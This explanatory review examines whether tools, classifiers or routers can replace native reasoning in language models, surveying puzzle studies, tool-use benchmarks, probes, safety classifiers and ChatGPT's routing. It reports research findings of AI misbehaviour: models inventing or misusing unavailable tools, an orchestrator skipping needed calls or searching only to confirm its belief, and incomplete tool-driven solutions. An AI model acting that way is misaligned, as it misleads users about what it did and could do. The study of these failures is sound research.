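If tools could replace trained reasoning, the accuracy gap between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model should shrink when both have the same tools. Researchers can test this by measuring the gap with and without tools. A smaller gap with tools suggests that tools provide some of the same benefits as trained reasoning, and a larger one suggests that reasoning helps a model use its tools. The comparison is not very informative if both models solve every problem or both solve none.

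### Apple's puzzles

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of model gave them no tools at all. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study that Apple released in June of that year, used four puzzles whose difficulty depends on a number n:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
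- In Checker Jumping, two groups of n checkers swap places along a line with one empty space.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of n blocks into a given order.

The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking on and off, using a simulator to check every move. Only the DeepSeek comparison is between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one, because turning off Claude's thinking doesn't undo its training.

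Shojaee and colleagues found that the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models depended on how hard the puzzles were. On the easiest puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both, although the reasoning models reached slightly harder puzzles before it did. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, despite having plenty of their 64,000-token budget left.

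Two models from 2026 tracked 1,000 room swaps without an error in Lee's test, so the collapse points are now mainly of historical interest. The study still matters here because it led other researchers to repeat the comparison with tools.

### The objection that the models had no tools

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) objected in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that the models had to type out every move instead of writing a program. They estimated that a Hanoi move takes about eight tokens, so the 8,191-move solution for 13 disks needs about 65,500 tokens, which is over the token limit. Even without that limit, a model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time would get the whole solution right only 44% of the time.

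Khan and colleagues gave Python to GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, and asked them to solve the River Crossing puzzle. Both succeeded with two to five pairs, usually by writing a program that searched through the possible moves. With 20 pairs and a boat for four, such a search takes too long. GPT-4o ran a faulty pattern and returned an invalid solution. o4-mini's first plan was also wrong, but the model simulated it, found the failure and switched to a method that worked.

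Both models could run a program, but only o4-mini used one to test its own plan. This illustrates how a gap between models can remain even when both have a tool, but it is only an anecdote, drawn from one published conversation per model at the hardest setting.

### The same puzzles with tools

*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) repeated the Apple puzzles with tools and reported that reasoning models "consistently outperform" non-reasoning models at every level of difficulty. The abstract mentions three pairs of models, but the results cover only two: DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and Qwen 3 with reasoning off and on.

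In the Python condition, the model wrote a program and an interpreter ran it. In the scratchpad condition, the model could spread its answer over up to five rounds. In each round, it wrote part of the solution and a note on the state of the puzzle, and it started the next round with only the instructions, the puzzle and the note. The table shows total successes out of 30, from five attempts at each of six puzzle sizes from n = 3 to n = 13.

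| Tool and puzzle | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3, reasoning off | Qwen 3, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, Hanoi | 12 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| None, River Crossing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| None, Blocks World | 7 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Scratchpad, Hanoi | 12 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Scratchpad, River Crossing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scratchpad, Blocks World | 6 | 21 | 14 | 6 |
| Python, Hanoi | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
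| Python, River Crossing | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Python, Blocks World | 6 | 30 | 12 | 30 |

Every model scored zero on Checker Jumping at every size, with or without tools.

With Python or the scratchpad, models with native reasoning usually tied with their partners without it and were sometimes ahead, so "consistently" is too strong. Including Checker Jumping, there are 48 comparisons for each tool. With Python, the reasoning models were ahead in 18 and tied in 30. With the scratchpad, they were ahead in seven, tied in 39 and behind in two. In another condition, where the models wrote a program and then worked through it themselves in text, the reasoning models were ahead in five comparisons and behind in five.

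The River Crossing result has a more serious problem. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, which means three seats for four or more pairs. With three seats, at most five pairs can cross. When there are agents on both banks, the rules allow only complete pairs on each bank. With n pairs, the first trip that splits the agents leaves at least n − 3 of them behind. At least one agent must return with the boat, so at least n − 2 are on the first bank before the next crossing. Further trips by single pairs make no progress, so all the remaining agents must eventually cross together, and they fit only if n − 2 is at most three. Yet Song and colleagues report 16 successes for DeepSeek-R1 with seven to 13 pairs. Either its programs used a larger boat or the checker accepted invalid solutions.

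The zero scores on Checker Jumping are also suspicious. With three checkers on each side, the puzzle has only 140 arrangements, so a short search program should find the answer. A fault in the prompt or in the code that graded the answers seems more likely than all four models failing to write such a program.

Blocks World provides better evidence. With Python, each model scored the same at all six sizes, which suggests that each attempt produced one program that worked for either every size or none. If so, one of DeepSeek-V3's five programs worked and all five of R1's did. For Qwen 3, two of five worked with reasoning off and all five with it on. The samples are small, and the prompt asked for code without a chain of thought, though the reasoning models could still reason before answering. Letting DeepSeek-V3 plan in writing before it programmed might have closed part of the gap.

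With Python, the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models closed completely on Hanoi but grew on Blocks World. Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginning programmers, so every model could write the program. Blocks World required the model to work out a method for itself, and an interpreter only helps with carrying one out.

The objection about length also doesn't explain every failure without tools. DeepSeek-R1 solved the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi in all five attempts, but the nine-disk version in none. Khan and colleagues estimate that the nine-disk solution takes about 4,100 tokens, far fewer than the 64,000 that R1 could write.

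### Mathematics and search with tools on and off

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems, chosen because Python was useful but not enough to solve them. Each model answered the problems with and without its developer's own code interpreter, and chose when to use the interpreter if it had one.

| Model | Type | Accuracy without tool (%) | Accuracy with tool (%) |
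|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Non-reasoning | 30.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Non-reasoning | 24.6 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Non-reasoning | 24.3 | 25.1 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 45.1 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | 45.4 | 45.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Reasoning | 28.0 | 40.5 |

The non-reasoning models gained 0.6 points on average and the reasoning models gained 9.1, which widened the gap between the groups from 20 points to 29. However, the models are not matched pairs, and two of the four reasoning models account for most of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained no more than the non-reasoning models. The choice of problems also favours models that can do the part of a problem that Python cannot.

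Testing the same model with reasoning on and off avoids the problem of matching different models. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3 models in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, both without tools and with web search, Python and a file reader. The table, calculated from their results, shows how many percentage points native reasoning added in each case.

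| Benchmark | 8B, no tools | 8B, tools | 32B, no tools | 32B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | 3.7 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 5.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 18.4 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| MuSiQue (questions needing several searches) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | −1.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
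| Average | 5.5 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

Tools did not reduce the average benefit of reasoning at either size. The only clear reduction was for the larger model on AIME, where it amounted to four of 60 problems. Reasoning seems to help partly by making a model more selective about when to search. On the science questions, tools lowered the larger model's score from 53.5% to 47.0% with reasoning off, but by only one percentage point with reasoning on. Żywot and colleagues attribute such losses to search results that override correct knowledge.

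Like Claude in Apple's study, these models keep their training when reasoning is turned off, so the results do not show how much worse a non-reasoning model would do.

### Counting attempts and rounds of tool use

Pass@k helps separate new abilities from greater reliability, but a model with tools also has a limited number of rounds in which to use them. Suppose the earphone shop's model must find a delivery date. One search of the customer records returns an order number, and a second search with that number returns the date. If the model can search only once per attempt, extra attempts help little because it would have to guess the order number.

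Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) define PASS@(k,T) in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of interaction. They estimate it by applying the usual pass@k formula to attempts under the T-round limit. With T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k. If PASS@(k,T) rises with k, sampling more attempts helps, and if it rises with T, the model is using something from later rounds that repeated attempts with fewer rounds do not provide.

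Zhai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, and trained two versions on the same 200 questions. One was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and the other to imitate worked solutions. All the versions wrote a thought before each search. The table shows how many of 100 test problems in each category a model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search allowed per attempt.

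| Category | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what a model can do when one search depends on another, but their mathematics results are a reason for caution. They expected no effect in mathematics because training included none, yet results changed on six problems, the same number as in the category with dependent searches. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly 22% of the time.

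The two search categories together have ten gains and two losses, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that training helped with search. But each category has five gains and one loss, so the results don't support the claim that the expansion is specific to dependent searches.

After imitation training, the model could solve 73 problems with dependent searches, down from 77; it gained three and lost seven. The difference between imitation and reinforcement learning was clearer, with nine problems solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation. That split would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Imitation also made the model's searches less varied, with an average of 15 different search sequences per problem, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

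The trained model outperformed the base model only when given several attempts. On a single attempt at the dependent searches, the base model was right 36.3% of the time and the trained model 33.5%. In mathematics, by contrast, training usually improves mainly the first answer. Search rounds after the second hardly helped either model, so the trained model's advantage did not come from longer chains of searches.

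### Invented tools and skipped calls

Reasoning can also make tool use worse. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that need a particular tool, such as the current time in a named village, without providing that tool. The models had no tools in half of the test and an irrelevant one in the other half, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to say that the tool was missing. A language model flagged responses in which the tested model acted as if it had the missing tool or misused the irrelevant one.

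The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool tasks, with the same data and reward. One called tools directly, and the other had to reason before it acted.

| Version | Invented or misused a tool, none available | Invented or misused a tool, irrelevant one available | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
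| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Most of the increase in invented tool calls came with the reasoning, but the version that reasoned also learned the tool tasks better. It may have acquired a stronger habit of using tools, whether or not they exist. Training on school mathematics without tools also raised the rate of invented calls, so practice with tools cannot be the whole explanation. The model's ability to follow ordinary instructions barely changed.

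Results from other models suggest that developers can largely avoid the problem. When Qwen3-8B had no tools, it invented one in about 12 of 296 cases with reasoning off and 16 with it on. For Qwen3-32B, the counts were about 15 and 26. Irrelevant tools led to more errors, and the smaller model's error rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% when reasoning was on. Yin and colleagues reduced the errors of the model they had trained by teaching it to prefer honest responses, but it then did worse on real tool tasks.

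Reasoning can also lead a model to skip a tool call that it needs. Żywot and colleagues built a system in which one model, the orchestrator, plans the work and passes tasks to other models that have tools. In one case, the orchestrator did a calculation in its reasoning instead of sending it to the model that could run code, and got it wrong. In another, it worded a search to confirm what it already believed. In a third, it decided that an online document was inaccessible without trying to open it. The version without reasoning made the necessary call in all three cases.

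These are selected examples, and the study does not report how often such failures occur. It also describes a case in which reasoning prevented a failure. Without reasoning, an orchestrator called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With reasoning, it identified the tool as missing and found the answer with one web search. Overall, reasoning raised the system's GAIA score from 12.7% to 23.0% and reduced the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1.

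### Errors that come with tool access

Both kinds of model make some of the same errors when given a tool. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe "tool-induced myopia", in which a model restricts its reasoning to what the tool can compute. For example, a model asked for the minimum of an expression may run a numerical search and report the smallest value it finds, without showing that no smaller value exists. The answer can be right even though the solution is incomplete.

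Among correct answers, the share of reference-solution steps that were missing rose for all seven models when they had the interpreter, by between 0.7 and 5 percentage points. This measure can penalise a valid solution that takes a different route, so a small rise does not necessarily indicate an error. GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the reasoning in the solutions without tools for five of the seven models. The two exceptions, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, were reasoning models and had improved most in accuracy. Native reasoning may therefore offer some protection, but GPT-5's own solutions became less complete with the tool.

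*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026), an audit of six models on five benchmarks, found that the models often request part of an image and then do not use what comes back. A minority of well-judged calls produced most of the gain in accuracy. A tool can therefore improve average accuracy even when many calls to it contribute nothing.

### Training reasoning and tool use together

Developers increasingly train reasoning and tool use together. A common approach first trains the model on examples that show when to run code and how to read its output. It then applies reinforcement learning, during which the model can pause its reasoning to run code, read the result and continue.

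Let hᵢ be everything in the context before round i. In each round, the model writes reasoning rᵢ and a call cᵢ, and the tool returns oᵢ. After the last round, the context is h and the model writes its answer y. The probability of the whole sequence is

P = [∏ᵢ p(rᵢ | hᵢ) p(cᵢ | hᵢ, rᵢ) q(oᵢ | cᵢ)] · p(y | h).

Training adjusts the logarithm of this product, which is a sum with one term per factor. The terms for q do not depend on the model's weights, so they have no effect on the update. In practice, the training program skips the tokens that the tool returned. With a single reward for the final answer, the same advantage A multiplies all the remaining terms:

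update ∝ A · ∇[∑ᵢ (log p(rᵢ | hᵢ) + log p(cᵢ | hᵢ, rᵢ)) + log p(y | h)].

If the shop's model looks up a delivery date and then decides a refund claim correctly, this update makes the reasoning before the lookup, the lookup and the final decision all more probable. It also makes any pointless search along the way more probable, because it reinforces every part of a successful attempt.

In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to assign credit more precisely when a model has to find the right tools among 16,000. They rewarded a search only if it was the first in that attempt to find a needed tool, and gave more credit when other attempts had missed that tool. The final choice earned a reward only if the model had already found every tool it needed. When they replaced the rewards for individual searches with a single reward for the final outcome, the model's average number of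 search rounds fell from four to two.

The full method raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's F1 score, which drops when a model misses needed tools or chooses unneeded ones, from 0.408 to 0.531. Without this training, GPT-5.5 scored 0.569 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.560. Training a small model on this skill can therefore bring it close to much larger models. But on tasks that combined tools from different categories, the trained Qwen model scored 0.284, compared with 0.410 for Claude Opus 4.7.

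The reward column in the table from Yin and colleagues is the closest to a direct test of what reasoning adds to this kind of training. Both trained versions had the same starting model, tools, data and reward, but the one that reasoned before acting scored 0.45, while the one that acted directly scored 0.28. Reinforcement learning on tool calls alone therefore did not close the gap. However, the experiment used only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and did not give the direct version an equal number of tokens, so the extra computation may explain part of the difference.

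Zhai and colleagues tested whether training had changed the reasoning before a search or the search itself. The base model predicted the trained model's searches more easily than its reasoning, which they take to suggest that most of the change was in the reasoning. But search queries may be easier to predict in any model, since they often repeat names from the question. When the researchers combined one model's searches with the other's final reasoning, accuracy changed by less than two points, which was within the noise. In this experiment, it was hard to attribute the gain to reasoning or tool use alone.

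A reasoning model trained to reason and use tools together has practised deciding when to call a tool, writing the call and using the result, all within its reasoning. Taking away its tools, as in Apple's test, or switching off its reasoning therefore removes part of the procedure it learned. A fairer comparison would be with a model that had equally thorough reinforcement learning on the same tools but never learned to write extended reasoning before its calls.

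## Is handing a decision to a classifier or router a form of deliberation?

A shop could use a classifier instead of its language model to decide refund claims. The classifier would label each claim "allow" or "deny", and the language model would only pass on the result. From outside, this can look like deliberation because the language model stops and consults the classifier before answering.

### How a classifier reaches a label

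Training a classifier requires examples that already have labels. The shop might use 20,000 past claims, each with the decision a member of staff made. A program turns each claim into a list of numbers x, and training finds weights w and an offset b that make

p = σ(w · x + b)

close to 1 for claims that staff allowed and close to 0 for those they denied. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A neural network can replace the weighted sum, but it still turns one input into one score.

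The developer then chooses a threshold τ, and the classifier returns "allow" if p is at least τ. If wrongly allowing a refund costs the shop A and wrongly denying one costs D, allowing is cheaper on average when p exceeds A/(A + D). With A = £60 and D = £20, the threshold should be 0.75. If the earphone claim scores 0.70, the main model receives the word "deny" with no reason and usually no score.

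This classifier meets none of the three conditions in the functional definition of deliberation. It produces no intermediate consideration that a later step could use, it cannot go back to the claim after scoring it, and it does the same amount of computation for every claim. In a deep network, the early layers influence the later ones, but the network cannot add another layer or reread the policy. The staff who decided the 20,000 claims may well have deliberated, but the classifier learned to predict their conclusions without repeating their steps.

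### Signals that a model needs a tool

A classifier can also take a language model's activations as input, and researchers call this kind a probe. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether a model's internal state, before the model has written anything, shows that it needs a tool.

Their tasks covered calculation, factual knowledge and long procedures, at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for 20 + 20 or the capital of France, and a hard one for trillion-scale arithmetic or a fact about an invented organisation. To label the tasks, they had each model answer without tools and marked a task as needing a tool if the model got it wrong. They then ran the model once over each question, recorded the last token's activations in every layer, and trained a probe of the kind described above on 900 tasks.

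On 2,250 other tasks, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen task that needs a tool higher than a randomly chosen task that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A program used the score to choose the first sentence of the model's response, which said either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. The model could still ignore this sentence. Sun and colleagues compared the method with prompted reasoning, in which the model had to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and the average number of tool calls per task, calculated from their results. For the prompted-reasoning column, the prompt also included an instruction to use tools sparingly.

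| Model | AUROC of probe | No intervention | Prompted reasoning | Probe, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 88.2%, 1.20 | 73.2%, 0.52 | 88.3%, 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.95 | 89.2%, 0.94 | 72.5%, 0.24 | 88.5%, 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 93.7%, 0.98 | 85.5%, 0.46 | 92.4%, 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 94.1%, 1.07 | 87.9%, 0.55 | 90.1%, 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 79.5%, 1.65 | 36.4%, 0.00 | 69.7%, 1.06 |
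| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 83.1%, 1.95 | 54.1%, 0.00 | 88.3%, 1.28 |

On average, the probe cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Prompted reasoning did much worse, but the Llama results exaggerate the difference. The Llama models generated text saying they would call a tool but never produced a valid call, which is a formatting failure rather than poor judgement about when to use a tool. The scores are closer when both methods use the same number of calls. With about 1,025 calls over the whole test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 84.8% with the probe and 83.4% with prompted reasoning.

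Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning about whether to use a tool is "largely superficial". That goes further than their evidence, because they tested prompted reasoning, not native reasoning. The same prompting also raised their smallest model's accuracy from 21.2% to 55.7% on three-step tasks in which each step depended on the result of the previous one.

The probes may also have picked up how hard a question looks, for example from very large numbers or unfamiliar names in its text. A second probe, trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, did nearly as well at a similar number of calls (82.2% against 84.8%). On six ordinary question-answering benchmarks, the AUROC of the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct probe fell to between 0.68 and 0.80. Still, the activations held information that the model did not fully use. Asking this model whether it could manage without a tool, and acting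 on its reply, gave 87.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the probe at the same number of calls.

### Early signals in reasoning models

The same kind of signal also appears in models with reasoning training. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict whether the model would call a tool. Just before the first reasoning token, the AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The probe's prediction at that point matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

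The researchers then added or subtracted a steering vector for calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the vector was added or subtracted. A vector for an unrelated distinction reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it could not play music, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

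If the decision exists before the reasoning begins, native reasoning might sometimes be no more deliberative than a classifier that also produces an explanation. But the researchers applied the vector during the reasoning as well as before it, so the reversals do not show that the model's initial state determined the outcome. A probe may also detect something other than a decision. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, a probe's accuracy at identifying which of five types of intervention a case called for was 50.6% before any reasoning and only 33.5% afterwards. The study attributes the early signal mainly to the model's understanding of its input.

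### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

Many decisions need no deliberation. If a customer returns unopened earphones after four days, a model answering directly, a classifier and a reasoning model will all allow the refund. We can't tell from their agreement how each one reached the decision.

The strength of such evidence depends on the ratio

P(equal accuracy | the classifier deliberates) / P(equal accuracy | it does not).

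On easy claims, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too, and the result should barely change anyone's mind. Deciding whether to call a calculator for 20 + 20 is similarly easy. The probes by Sun and colleagues therefore show that many decisions about tools are simple enough to make with a single weighted sum.

Harder claims are more informative, but a classifier can get them right without deliberating if its training data contained enough similar claims. For example, an exception that puzzles a new employee may appear 300 times in the shop's records.

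### Trained classifiers and models that read the policy

A reasoning model can also act as a classifier. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight reasoning models that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and return a label. The developer can change the policy with every request. Such a model can meet all three conditions for deliberation, even though the system that called it may receive only a one-word label.

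OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with the gpt-oss models they came from, with GPT-5's reasoning model and with Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI model. In the first test, a model had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The other two columns give F1 scores, which fall when a model misses harmful content or flags harmless content.

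| Model | Every policy right | OpenAI moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column look low because mistakes accumulate across policies. If there were ten policies and mistakes were independent, a model that got each label right 92.6% of the time would get all ten right only 46% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. The gpt-oss models could already reason, so the rise from about 32% to between 44% and 46% came from further training in applying policies.

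All six models in the table read the policy, so the table does not show how a trained classifier would have done. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still be more accurate, and suggests training one for more complex risks, but gives no figure for the gap. A classifier also takes less time and compute. A probe like those of Sun and colleagues adds less than a millisecond to a pass the language model makes anyway, whereas a reasoning model must generate its reasoning token by token. OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard too slow and expensive to run easily on all of a platform's content. With Safety Reasoner, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth assessing, and sometimes lets the reasoning finish after the user has received a response.

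OpenAI says the policy-reading model suits subtle subjects that small classifiers handle badly, risks that a developer has too few examples of, and cases where a well-explained label matters more than speed. A trained classifier is better when the rules are stable, there are many labelled examples and the volume is high.

### A policy that changes overnight

Suppose the shop shortens the period for reporting a fault from 14 days to seven at midnight. The owner of the earphones noticed the fault nine days ago, so the right decision changes from allowing the refund to denying it.

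Updating a model that reads the policy takes one changed number in its prompt. The model can then compare nine with seven, find that the exception no longer applies and fall back on the first two clauses. The classifier keeps allowing the claim because its weights still reflect decisions made under the old rule.

Suppose also that the classifier was right 96% of the time under the old policy and the policy-reading model 93%, and that the change reverses the correct decision for 40 of every 1,000 claims. If the classifier was as accurate on those 40 as on the rest, it now gets about 38 of them wrong, and its overall accuracy falls to 92.3%. The policy-reading model stays at 93% if it applies the new rule as well as the old one. In general, with a the classifier's old accuracy and b the other model's, the classifier loses its lead when the share of reversed claims exceeds

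(a − b) / (2a − 1),

which is 3.3% here. The new mistakes also all go in the same direction, since each one grants a refund that the shop no longer offers.

The classifier is easy to update after a change this simple. If the records include the date each customer noticed the fault, a program can relabel the old claims and the shop can retrain its classifier the same night. A new clause that excludes "damage caused by careless use" would be much harder to handle, because somebody would have to read old claims and decide which ones it covers.

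Reading a policy is not enough for deliberation, though. A developer could train a classifier on many policies, with the policy text in its input, and the classifier might adapt to the new number in a single pass, without intermediate steps.

### ChatGPT's router and its replacement

A router is a classifier whose labels are models, modes or tools. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT combined a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chose which of the two would answer each request. According to OpenAI, the router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Its training signals included measured correctness, how often users switched models and which responses they preferred.

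In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing a router for sensitive and emotional conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the router worked one message at a time and switched models only temporarily.

OpenAI has since removed most automatic routing between fast and reasoning modes. In December 2025, it stopped automatically switching Free and Go users to reasoning, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. With GPT-5.5, the fast mode could still pass a request to the reasoning mode, but users could turn this off. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that one model would handle both instant answers and deeper reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, who would set the amount of thinking with a slider.

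By October, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changed the level on those plans, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, although the system could still switch automatically for safety. In late November, GPT-6.2 alone covered every level from Instant to Extra High for users who had received the update. According to OpenAI, business customers still had a setting that controlled whether ChatGPT added thinking automatically when they chose Instant. Most users therefore now make the decision that the router used to make.

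### Why sending a request to a reasoner is not reasoning

If g(m | x) is the probability that the router sends request x to mode m, the probability of answer y is

P(y | x) = Σ g(m | x) pₘ(y | x),

where the sum runs over the modes. The router affects only the first factor. It might send the earphone claim to the reasoning mode because the message is long and mentions several dates, without comparing any of those dates with the policy. A court clerk who assigns a difficult case to an experienced judge has made a useful decision, but has not decided the case.

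A router can still improve results. Suppose that 70% of claims are simple, and both modes get 98% of them right. On the other 30%, which are complicated, the fast mode is right 60% of the time and the reasoning mode 90%. Using the fast mode for everything gives 86.6% accuracy. Sending a random 30% of claims to the reasoning mode raises that to 89.3%, and sending exactly the complicated 30% raises it to 95.6%, the same as reasoning about every claim. Routing by difficulty adds 6.3 points over random routing because the reasoning mode can solve claims that the fast mode cannot, so the same router would add nothing if it chose between two identical fast models.

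Routing overlaps with one part of deliberation, control over when to stop, because it determines whether extended reasoning starts. But the router makes that choice once, before any work on the claim, whereas a reasoning model can continue if the claim turns out partway through to be harder than it looked.

### Can a chain of classifiers deliberate?

A defender of classifiers can reply that a language model is itself a classifier. Each forward pass scores a fixed set of labels, the tokens in the vocabulary, and native reasoning is a long series of these passes. If thousands of passes can amount to deliberation, a chain of smaller classifiers should be able to deliberate too, provided each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

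This argument is sound under the functional definition. The shop could build such a chain for the earphone claim, with a program that keeps a record of the labels and gives it to every later classifier:

1. "Is the claim late?" returns "yes", and the program records a provisional "deny".
2. "What should be checked next?" returns "fault clause".
3. "Did the customer report the fault in time?" returns "yes" under the original 14-day rule, and the record changes to "allow".
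4. "What should be checked next?" returns "opened goods".
5. "Does the fault clause override that exclusion too?" returns "yes".
6. "What should be checked next?" returns "nothing", and the program stops.

The labels are intermediate considerations, the third call reverses a provisional decision, and the last call ends the process. No single call does all of this, so the deliberation is in the record and in how each result affects what happens next. It begins when a later call can overturn an earlier conclusion and the results so far, rather than a fixed schedule, determine whether another call follows.

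Without those links, the same classifiers no longer deliberate. Suppose three of them read the claim separately and vote. Lateness and opened packaging count towards "deny", the fault counts towards "allow", and the shop wrongly refuses the refund by two votes to one. But replacing one classifier in the chain with a lookup table that returns the same labels would not stop the chain from deliberating. A single forward pass in a reasoning model plays the same role as a single call in the chain.

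If a language model picks each classifier and interprets the labels, much of the deliberation may be in the text it writes between calls. The hybrid system by Venhoff and colleagues similarly combined classification with written reasoning. Its classifier repeatedly chose a type of reasoning step based on text that its earlier choices had shaped.

The chain's main weakness is that it can only account for what its designer listed. A label from a short list adds only a few bits of information. If no label means "the customer's dates contradict the courier's", the chain cannot account for that possibility, whereas a reasoning model can write it down. Errors also build up along the chain unless a later call catches them. The designer could add more labels and train the classifiers on longer records, but a chain with enough labels to express any consideration would be a language model that reasons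 in text.

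## What experiment would separate a difference in kind from one of degree?

Most published comparisons change several factors at once, so both sides can explain the results. In a better experiment, researchers would vary only reasoning training and state in advance which results would count against each side.

### Two hypotheses that can fail

Take two versions of one model, one with reasoning training and one without. Give both the same scratchpad and the same number of tokens, B, for each problem. The gap between them is

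G(B) = accuracy of the trained model − accuracy of the untrained model.

If the difference is one of degree, G(B) should shrink steadily towards zero as B grows, because the untrained model can make up for less efficient reasoning by writing more. If it is one of kind, G(B) should level off above zero on problems that researchers can identify before they see the results.

No experiment can test every token budget, so the researchers have to choose a few. They might test 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens and treat gaps under three percentage points as negligible. The results would support a difference of degree if the 95% confidence interval for the gap at 32,000 tokens lay entirely within three points of zero. They would support a difference in kind if that interval lay entirely above three points and the gap had not clearly fallen between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Any other result would be inconclusive,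 including a gap that is still large but shrinking.

A gap can also close because the problems are too easy, so the test needs problems that the trained model still sometimes fails at the largest budget.

### The design, step by step

1. Choose two checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, that share a base model and differ only in reasoning training.
2. Generate new problems, graded by the number of steps that depend on one another.
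3. Run both checkpoints on every problem in the conditions below.
4. Match the tokens that each condition uses and the number of attempts.
5. Tune the prompts on practice problems, then publish the prompts, budgets and pass rules before the main run.

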